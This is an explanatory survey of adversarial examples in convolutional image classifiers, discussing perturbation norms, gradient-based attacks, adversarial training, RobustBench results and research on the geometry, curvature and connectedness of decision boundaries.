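# What adversarial examples show about the decision boundaries of convolutional networks, and whether they are a sign of overfitting

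## Adversarial examples and decision boundaries: the terms and the puzzle

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still put it in the same class. Most of the research concerns images and convolutional neural networks, which came to dominate image recognition after one of them, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly. After someone adds a faint layer of noise, the network labels it a wombat, although it looks the same to a person.

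Adversarial examples may be a sign that the network has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidental details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. A function that bends sharply around individual training images could well leave regions with the wrong label right beside them. Yet networks with adversarial examples are often very accurate on new images, which is unusual for an overfitted model. Whether overfitting is the explanation depends on where the boundaries between classes run and what shape they have.

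### Images as points, networks as functions

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. If every value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum), every possible image of that size is a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and altering an image slightly moves its point a short distance. At the usual resolution for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the cube has 150,528 dimensions. Almost all points in these cubes look like television static. Natural photographs lie near a thin, low-dimensional part of the space, which researchers call the data manifold.

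A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one score per class; its answer is the class with the highest score. Petersen and Zech write a neural network as f = T<sub>L+1</sub> ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ T<sub>1</sub> ∘ σ ∘ T<sub>0</sub>, which alternates two operations. Each T forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. The function σ acts on every sum separately, and in most image networks it replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional network restricts the weights by having a layer slide a small grid of them, called a filter, across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position. The first layer of AlexNet has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low score. Standard training uses only unaltered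 images. A separate test set, not used in training, measures how well the network does on new images from the same source.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. On one side the network labels an input "cat", for example, and on the other "dog". In a space of 3,072 dimensions the boundary is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. Nobody can draw such a surface, so everything known about its shape comes from theorems or from probing it along chosen lines and planes. The simplest property to probe is an image's boundary distance, the length of the smallest change that moves it across the boundary. If the network classifies an image correctly but the boundary distance is tiny, the image has an adversarial example next to it, provided that a person would still give both versions the same label.

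Petersen and Zech make that condition explicit by comparing the trained classifier with a "ground-truth" classifier, which represents human judgement and can also declare an input meaningless. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example to x if it lies within a small distance of x, the ground-truth classifier puts both in the same meaningful class, and the trained classifier classifies x correctly but x′ incorrectly. A change that turns a 3 into an 8 by human judgement therefore does not count, however small it is.

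### How large is a small change?

Length in this space depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The l2 norm of δ, the list of changes to the individual values, is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) explain in their survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, that the l2 norm stays small when an attacker makes many slight changes and grows with a few big ones, while a limit on the l-infinity norm caps the change to each value but lets the attacker change all of them. Some researchers also use the l0 norm, which counts how many values change.

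The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make in the stated norm. The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Ordinary image files store each colour value in steps from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight steps. The longest change within this budget, measured in the l2 norm, moves all 3,072 values by the full amount and has length (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 512 as the expected squared distance between two points drawn at random from the CIFAR-10 cube. That corresponds to a distance of roughly 22.6, about thirteen times the longest change the budget allows.

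The conversion works less well in reverse, because an l2 limit does not determine how far each value moves. Another common limit for CIFAR-10 is an l2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly, that moves each value by only about 2.3 steps out of 255, but an attacker could also put the whole change into one value and shift it by half its range. At ImageNet's 150,528 values, the same 8/255 per value allows an l2 length of about 12.2, seven times what it allows on CIFAR-10. Any statement that a boundary is "close" therefore needs to include a norm and an image size.

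### The discovery, and how an attack searches

Serban and colleagues trace adversarial examples back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by changing the wording of e-mails. That early work did not yet involve finding the smallest change that would succeed. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to search for inputs, including malicious PDF files, that would evade a classifier.

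Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change with the smallest l2 length that makes the network output that label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the length of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the weight until the label flipped. They altered a set of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich". Across 64 examples made from randomly chosen images, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value. For every network and sample they tried, they found an adversarial example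 that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

Their search, like most later ones, relies on the gradient. Training already computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker who knows the network can hold the weights fixed and run the same computation for the pixel values, which gives the direction in input space along which the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step that way, trims the total change back to the budget wherever it has gone over, and computes the gradient afresh at the new point. For an l-infinity budget one such step reads

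new x = P( x + α · sign(∇<sub>x</sub> loss(x, y)) ),

where y is the correct label, α the step size and P the trimming. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, because the budget charges nothing extra for moving all the values at once. A single step of full size is the fast gradient sign method; strong attacks take many small steps and often start again from several random points. In a targeted attack the attacker lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the right one.

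The effect of a change to an image depends heavily on its direction, as Szegedy and colleagues showed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of a pixel value, left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got about half of them right. Optimised changes of around 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

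The defence that has lasted best is to use the attack as training material. In adversarial training, every step first attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Serban and colleagues write this as one problem nested in another:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ].

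The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so the training procedure has to compute new ones at each step, and adversarial training therefore takes several times as much computation as standard training. Adversarial training also ties the defence to the norm and the budget that the trainer picked.

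Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks within the budget. Accuracy on unaltered test images is called clean accuracy. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that no change within the budget could make the network misclassify, but nobody can check every possible change. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a measured value is therefore an upper bound, because a new attack can lower it but not raise it.

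Better attacks have repeatedly lowered networks' robustness scores. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores networks with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, and lists a lower figure beside the score when a better attack produces one. One network with an unusual activation function fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, and another that builds on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. In such cases the defence had made the boundary harder for the attacks to find, but had not moved it as far from the inputs as the first score implied.

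The table gives RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at the budget of 8/255, as they stood in April 2026.

| Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues, 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
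| Best entry overall, from 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top row shows the result that needs explaining. A WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary convolutional network, labels almost 95% of new photographs correctly, but practically none under attack. An early front page of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, also lists 0.00% accuracy for the same kind of network under the smaller l2 budget, at a length of 0.5.

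The rows below show that training can move the boundary away from most images. This progress has come with much larger networks and enormous amounts of extra data, though, and attacks still make even the best entry misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is wider on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy in the l-infinity norm, a record at the time, with a one-billion-parameter model trained on one billion images.

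### The puzzle

A standard network classifies new test images correctly nearly every time, which suggests that its decision boundaries run through the empty space between classes. Yet a small change to an image of a cat can make the network classify it as a truck, even when the cat is perfectly clear rather than blurred or half-hidden. Salvatore and colleagues ask why, in standard networks, any image lies close to any other class. Szegedy and colleagues noted from the start that the existence of such inputs appeared to contradict the network's ability to generalise.

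A classifier can have high test accuracy and zero robust accuracy without contradiction. Petersen and Zech work through the possible cases. A classifier that agrees with human judgement on every image the source of the data could produce can still have adversarial examples, because the source would not produce a photograph with a calculated layer of noise, and neither the training set nor the test set constrains the classifier on such images. Perfect accuracy would rule out adversarial examples only if the data covered every meaningful input. Conversely, errors on ordinary data do not guarantee adversarial examples, since the misclassified images may all lie far from the correctly classified ones. These cases do not explain why trained networks so regularly combine high test accuracy with a boundary very near to almost every image, when there seems to be plenty of room to put it elsewhere.

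Researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Serban and colleagues found no universally accepted hypothesis in 2020, and Salvatore and colleagues still called their origins mysterious in March 2026. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that misclassified inputs lie in small, isolated pockets, too rare for random sampling to hit but so densely scattered that there is one beside every image. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If the scores respond almost linearly to the input, thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large one. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed that the boundary separates the classes correctly along the data manifold but is tilted so far that it nearly touches the manifold. Most people turn to overfitting as the explanation, but the word can refer to a gap between training and test error, the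 memorising of wrong labels, or something that goes wrong during adversarial training. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that the networks have learned non-robust features, which are real regularities that predict the label on new images but that a small change can reverse.

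## How close the boundary lies, and in how many directions

An attack can make a network mislabel almost any image with a tiny change, whereas random noise of the same size almost never does. Szegedy and colleagues fooled three small MNIST networks on every digit with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise of the same strength left the networks' error at 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above their error of about 2% without noise.

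"Intriguing properties of neural networks" hypothesized that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets, and compared them with the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two points on a line, but a point picked at random has zero probability of being rational.

The comparison cannot be literally true of a neural network, because a network's scores change continuously with the input. If "ostrich" has strictly the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. Adversarial examples therefore belong to regions with volume, and the dispute is about how large these regions are. They may be small pockets, or a very large region of the wrong class may lie beside the image, separated from it by a broad boundary, and the attack finds the shortest way across.

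The 2013 experiments already fit poorly with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. Szegedy and colleagues also enlarged their changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 in the same direction, and each network still got every digit wrong. If the pockets were small, many of the larger changes should have carried the images past them. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) cites Tabacof and Valle's finding that adversarial examples fill dense regions of pixel space and are not isolated points.

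### Why random noise rarely crosses a nearby boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. Only the part of a step perpendicular to the boundary changes the image's distance from it. A random step in d dimensions spreads its length over d perpendicular axes, so it typically moves the image only about 1/√d of that length towards the boundary or away from it. To cross the boundary, a random step therefore has to be about r√d long, which is 55 times the boundary distance for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

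A flat boundary can pass very close to an image, with half of the space on the wrong side, and short random steps from the image will almost never cross it. The failure of random noise to change the classification is therefore not evidence that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

Fawzi and colleagues proved this relation for flat boundaries and extended it to boundaries that bend only slightly. They also analyzed an intermediate case, where the attacker is limited to a random subspace of m dimensions but can pick the best direction inside it. The shortest successful change is then about r√(d/m) long. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change ten times as long as the shortest one overall, which may still be invisible.

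They tested the prediction on four convolutional networks: two LeNets (a small early design), one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and the larger VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the smallest change that altered the label, and divided the length of that change by the predicted length. The ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network, with subspaces ranging from a quarter to a hundredth of the input's dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with small pockets of adversarial examples, because a random subspace that small would nearly always miss them, and there would be no reason for the lengths to follow √(d/m) so closely.

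The experiment is weaker evidence about single random directions, where the theorem holds only if the boundary is much flatter. Even the smallest subspaces that Fawzi and colleagues tested on ImageNet had about 1,500 dimensions. But they also showed that an attacker needs little freedom. In one demonstration, they used only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed faintly at various sizes and positions, and found one that nobody could see but that made the network label the picture a pineapple.

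### Reading the distance off the errors in noise

If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that a network gets wrong fixes the boundary distance exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to ask whether adversarial examples are closer than one should expect. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image. Along the perpendicular to the boundary, the noise is again Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If a share μ of the noisy copies crosses the boundary, then

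r = −σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary lies at a distance of 0.23, since Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise itself is visible and much longer, with a typical length of about σ√d. That is 5.54 on CIFAR-10, or 24 times the distance to the boundary, and 38.8 at ImageNet size, or 167 times the distance. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an adversarial change of length 0.23 moves each value by about one step out of 255, which is too little for anyone to see.

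To find out whether real networks follow the formula, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which each test image had 1% of its noisy copies misclassified, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. They tested ImageNet networks, as well as CIFAR-10 networks with standard training, training on noisy images, or adversarial training. Most images lay close to the line for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from that line most, and its boundary was farther away than the noise errors implied.

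The relation applies to one wrong class at a time, as their slice through a photograph of a panda illustrates. At σ = 0.08 the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, it would lie at 0.246, and a targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an error at only 0.024, with the label "indri" (a lemur), so the flat-boundary estimate for poodle overstates the distance to the nearest boundary about tenfold.

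A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a more general argument against pockets. For a given error rate in noise, the typical noisy copy is furthest from its nearest error when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If errors with the same total probability were scattered in many small pockets, they would be much closer to the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance for five networks and found it near the theoretical maximum. An exception they report is an adversarially trained MNIST network that had become more robust to small changes without improving in noise, so its boundary cannot be close to flat.

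### Apparent stability

A network can look stable in tests with random noise even when a decision boundary is nearby, because the noise rarely crosses it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes, such as airplanes and cats, and trained a small convolutional network on each pair. They moved every correctly classified image along the gradient until the network's label changed. For each image on which this attack succeeded, they then applied 2,000 random perturbations to the original at one, two, five and ten times the length of the attack. Most of the images kept their correct label under all of these perturbations, even though the largest ones made an airplane hard to make out.

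A flat boundary would produce this outcome. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation ten times as long as the boundary distance r moves the image towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.18r (one standard deviation). Crossing the boundary therefore takes a deviation of 5.5 standard deviations, which happens once or twice in a hundred million draws, so 2,000 draws will almost certainly include no crossing. Ford and colleagues saw errors in noise because their noise was longer relative to the boundary distance, 24 times as long in the worked example.

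Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which high accuracy, nearby errors and stability under noise occur together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is the plane halfway between them. If ε is small, the balls overlap almost completely. In many dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is on the correct side of the boundary and about ε from it. With ε = 0.05 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the classifier provably labels at least 98.9% of points correctly, and at least 98.9% have a wrongly labelled point within a distance of 0.1. At ImageNet size, fewer than one in a million random perturbations of up to 2.5, or fifty times ε, cause an error. These figures assume evenly spread points within the balls, but Sutton and colleagues prove similar results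 for uneven distributions and curved boundaries.

Training on noisy images is therefore an inefficient way to move the boundary farther away. To double the distance to a flat boundary from 0.23 to 0.47, a network has to reduce its error rate at σ = 0.1 from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million. Sutton and colleagues found that training with large random perturbations hardly reduced networks' susceptibility to attack and made them much less accurate. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate improvement from noise training, but many errors on noisy images remained. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

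### How many directions lead across

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues tried to count the independent directions in which an image has adversarial examples. They looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible that each fool the network alone, and found that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions.

The number of mutually perpendicular directions that lead across the boundary depends on the length of the changes as well as on the network. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, and the changes have length L. A unit vector in a given direction must then have a component of at least r/L perpendicular to the boundary for a change in that direction to reach it. The squares of these components sum to at most 1 over mutually perpendicular directions, so at most (L/r)² of them can lead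 across. This allows up to 25 directions when L is five times r, and up to 100 when L is ten times r. A count of 25 therefore does not require a complicated structure around the image, and it is far more than an isolated pocket would produce.

Still, 25 directions are very few out of hundreds or thousands, which is why random search fails. These few directions are also largely the same for every image of a class in the model of Sutton and colleagues. If a change pushes one point well past the boundary, the probability that it also pushes another point of the same class across approaches 1 as the dimension grows.

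### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues, in their preprint of March 2026, turn from the surroundings of single images to the whole region that a network assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as every input to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

{ x in [0,1]<sup>D</sup> : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of values in an image and p(c | x) the probability that the network assigns to c. They compare it with the natural images that people would confidently place in the class.

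To sample from this region, they start with an image whose values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient to raise the probability of class c, reset any value that leaves the permitted range, and repeat until the confidence passes 90%. They collect up to a million samples per class, each starting from a new random image.

They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ<sub>j</sub> of the samples along the principal axes of their covariance matrix:

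(Σ λ<sub>j</sub>)² / Σ λ<sub>j</sub>².

The first estimate equals 1 if the samples vary along a single axis and D if they vary equally along all D axes. The second estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds a value t with probability t<sup>−d</sup>, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with d, and for the networks' regions it mostly gives lower bounds on the dimension.

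| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Two-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural images, ImageNet | about 20 | not estimated |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | over 130,000 of 150,528 | not estimated |

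Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples come from the high dimension of these regions. A region that extends in nearly every dimension fills so much of the cube that any image must lie close to it, and since every class has such a region, every image lies close to every class. They predicted that more robust networks would have regions of lower dimension, and that regions of lower dimension would be further from a random starting point. Both correlations were clear in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The average squared distance from the starting noise to the region was close to zero for the regions of highest dimension and rose to about 600 for those of lowest dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

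The samples nearly always looked like noise to a person, with a few exceptions among the most robust networks. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, in classes with participation ratios of only 140, 133 and 80.

For the step from dimension to distance they offer a simplified model, in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random point x to the ellipsoid is

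E[distance²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent at all and shrinks steadily as d grows. The second covers the directions in which the ellipsoid extends, but perhaps not far enough. In their simulation, with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

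### Does the dimension cause the closeness?

The formula gives a reason to doubt it. With d = 3,060, the first term is only 2, so the result depends almost entirely on R, the size of the region. A ball of radius 0.1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its expected squared distance from a random point is about 507, almost the same as a single point's. A high-dimensional region is close to a random point only if it is also large. Even the large ellipsoids in the simulation are too far away. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 permits.

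It is also unclear what the participation ratio measures here. Because a network's confidence varies continuously, the inputs it classifies with over 90% confidence form a region with volume, which has all 3,072 dimensions whether the network is robust or standard. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the sampling began. A million D-dimensional images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000), or 3,063 for CIFAR-10, and Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 for the standard network. At ImageNet size the same calculation gives about 130,800, and they report over 130,000. The samples for standard networks therefore seem to be little more than slightly adjusted starting noise. This reading fits their control experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, in which the region for a prompt of random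 letters had the same estimated dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

The dimension and the distance are not independent measurements. Samples found near the starting noise remain noise-like and have a high measured dimension, but the farther the search has to move, the more the network's gradients shape the samples and the less evenly they spread. The two measurements would therefore probably be correlated whatever the origin of adversarial examples. The fixed 90% threshold strengthens the correlation. Robust networks usually assign only 60% to 70% confidence even to test images they classify correctly, so the search has to reach inputs that they classify with more confidence than most real photographs.

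Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have low-dimensional regions. That makes the correlation more striking, but it also means nobody has yet lowered the dimension directly and tested whether robustness improves. Adversarial training is designed to move the boundary away from images, and the lower dimension may be a by-product. One of their networks reaches 43.21% robust accuracy with participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can be considerably robust even when its regions remain almost full-dimensional by this measure.

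The sampling shows that, in a standard network, a search starting from almost any noise image has to move only a short distance to reach a confident answer for any chosen class. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from natural images and found slightly shorter distances, so this is not peculiar to noise. But the average distance to a confident region is a poor estimate of a particular photograph's distance to the boundary. In the most robust networks, the search from noise travels about 24 units on average, yet attacks still fool the same networks on some photographs with changes of at most 1.74 units.

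### Are nearby errors inevitable?

Several theorems imply that any classifier that makes some errors must have errors close to most inputs, whatever its architecture and training. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* for an artificial task whose two classes are concentric spheres. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all of the surface lies close to any equator. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, but even the edge of a small cap is not far from the equator, and so not far from most of the sphere. For a sphere of radius 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ<sup>−1</sup>(μ)/√d, where μ is the error rate and d is the dimension.

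In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% caps the average distance to the nearest misclassified point at about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.41 apart. Lowering the error rate to one in a million only raises the cap to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks that came close to this limit, and concluded that for this dataset the only way to make a classifier much more robust is to reduce its test error.

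The conclusion does not carry over to photographs. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench makes slightly more errors on unaltered test images than the standard one (6.3% against 5.2%), but its robust accuracy is 73.71%, while the standard network's is zero. Two networks with nearly equal test error can evidently have very different boundary distances, and standard networks are far from whatever limit applies to natural images. Ford and colleagues themselves allow that hard limits may exist that current classifiers have yet to approach.

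*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Ali Shafahi and colleagues, 2018) replaced the spheres with data spread over the whole cube of possible images. If a classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, most images of that class are either misclassified or within a short l2 distance of an input that the classifier labels differently, and this distance does not grow with the number of pixels. The guarantee is strong if the class is spread fairly evenly over the cube, but useless if the class is concentrated in a thin part of it. Natural images are concentrated in this way, as the estimates of 10 to 20 dimensions suggest.

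Sutton and colleagues raise a different objection, that such arguments do not explain why random noise does so little harm. They simulated two classes that fill complementary halves of a ball with no gap between them, a case that Shafahi's assumptions permit. Random perturbations changed the label of a substantial share of points, and adding dimensions made little difference. Real networks behave as if a small gap separated the classes, which keeps randomly perturbed points on the correct side but is too narrow to stop an attack.

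Ford and colleagues' version of the argument avoids assumptions about photographs, because the isoperimetric inequality applies to Gaussian noise around any single image. If a network misclassifies 22.5% of an image's noisy copies at σ = 0.15, at least half of all the noisy copies must be within 0.11 of an error. This bound holds for any classifier, but applying it to the clean image still relies on the measured flatness of the boundary.

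High dimension alone cannot explain adversarial examples, because people handle inputs with just as many dimensions and are not fooled by the changes that fool networks. Human vision is therefore a counterexample to any claim that covers all classifiers. It does not contradict the theorems, which apply only to classifiers that make errors at a given rate, because the usual definition of an adversarial example takes human judgement as the standard of correctness.

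Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in real image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in the l-infinity norm, nearly seven times the perturbation budget of 8/255, and test images are similarly far from training images of other classes. A boundary halfway across these gaps would be more than three times the budget away from every image. A classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust within the budget therefore exists, at least for the images in the dataset, but this does not show how to learn it from the training images alone. The simplest rule that places the boundary within these gaps is to give each new image the label of the nearest training image. This rule is robust around the training images but classifies new CIFAR-10 photographs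 poorly.

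## How curved and how connected the decision regions are

An overfitted classifier might put a separate region of the correct label around each training image, or have a boundary that winds tightly between neighbouring images. The experiments with noise and random subspaces suggest that the boundary is nearly flat on average, but an average over thousands of dimensions can hide strong bends in a few of them. Researchers have therefore searched for paths that stay inside a class's region and measured how its boundary bends.

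### Paths inside a class region

A region is connected if a continuous path joins any two of its points without leaving it. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for such paths in CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, on ImageNet. Their procedure starts with the straight line between two images that the network gives the same label. If part of the line lies outside the region, the procedure takes the midpoint, moves it into the region with the smallest possible change if it isn't already there, and repeats on both halves. They checked each path by sampling points along it at intervals of about a ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images.

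They tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the other two, an attack had altered the second image, which started as either a photograph from another class or random noise, until the network gave it the same label as the first. The network might label both images "puma", for example, although only one looked like a puma. The procedure found a path for every pair. The paths had ten intermediate points on average but were about 0.01% longer than the straight line. For comparison, a path with a single corner halfway along is 0.01% longer than the straight line if the corner lies off the line by 0.7% of the distance between the images.

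These paths link real photographs to adversarial examples with the same label, which is hard to reconcile with isolated islands. Three other networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, gave similar results. A path could still leave the region between two sampled points, but Fawzi and colleagues consider their check conservative. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar test on all the correctly classified images of ships in a test set. It found that 89% of the straight lines between pairs of these images stayed within the class, and that chains of such lines linked every image to every other.

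The regions are not convex, however. A convex region would contain every weighted average of its images. In the ImageNet networks, random blends of two images kept their label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it.

Nearly straight paths may exist because the network is vulnerable to adversarial examples. The regions of all classes pass close to almost every image, so wherever the straight line enters another class, a tiny change restores the label. A path that connects two images of pumas through images that show no puma is therefore poor evidence that the region matches the visual concept.

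Some network designs guarantee connected regions regardless of the training data. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) cites a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues about networks in which no layer is wider than the one before. Every decision region of such a network is connected if the weight matrices have full rank and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Ordinary convolutional networks do not meet these conditions, because they replace negative numbers with zero and their early layers usually hold more values than the image. The theorem therefore does not explain the paths in CaffeNet.

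### What curvature measures

An image can be drawn as a dot on a page, and the boundary as a line to its right. A straight line has zero curvature. The curvature is positive if the ends of the line bend towards the dot, so that the line begins to enclose it, and negative if they bend away, so that the other class bulges towards the dot. The size of the curvature at any point on the line is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the line there.

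If the boundary point nearest to the image is a distance r away, positive curvature there cannot exceed 1/r, though negative curvature has no such limit. A tighter positive curve would bring the boundary closer to the image somewhere else.

In more dimensions, the boundary can bend differently in each direction. Let F be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that F is zero on the boundary. The curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

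κ(v) = v<sup>T</sup>Hv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The principal curvatures are the values of κ along a particular set of perpendicular directions, which starts with the direction of greatest curvature and continues with the greatest among those that remain. A boundary in the CIFAR-10 cube has 3,071 of them at every point.

The boundary's curvature is harder to measure in most image networks because they replace negative numbers with zero, which makes their scores piecewise linear. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces and bends only where two pieces meet. The second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere, even if the pieces together form a strongly curved surface. Researchers therefore either compare gradients at nearby points or train networks with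 a smooth activation function.

### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundary for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), at the boundary points closest to 1,000 images. The great majority were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. Some of this asymmetry may arise because positive curvature has an upper limit at the boundary point nearest an image, where every measurement was taken.

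An earlier version of the study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), used the asymmetry to detect adversarial examples. A patch of boundary that bulges towards an image on one side looks hollow from the other, so the average curvature should change sign once an attack has moved the image across. The sign separated original from perturbed images with 93% to 97% accuracy in the two CIFAR-10 networks, although the preprint's text and table are inconsistent about which sign belongs to which. Detection was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as large, so an attacker could weaken it by moving images further past the boundary.

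The strongly curved directions were also much the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and combined them into 200 shared directions, about 6.5% of the total. Near new images, the boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Noise confined to the 200 directions caused far more errors than noise perpendicular to them. For LeNet, the part of an adversarial change along the shared directions was 64% as long as the whole change, compared with 25% for random noise.

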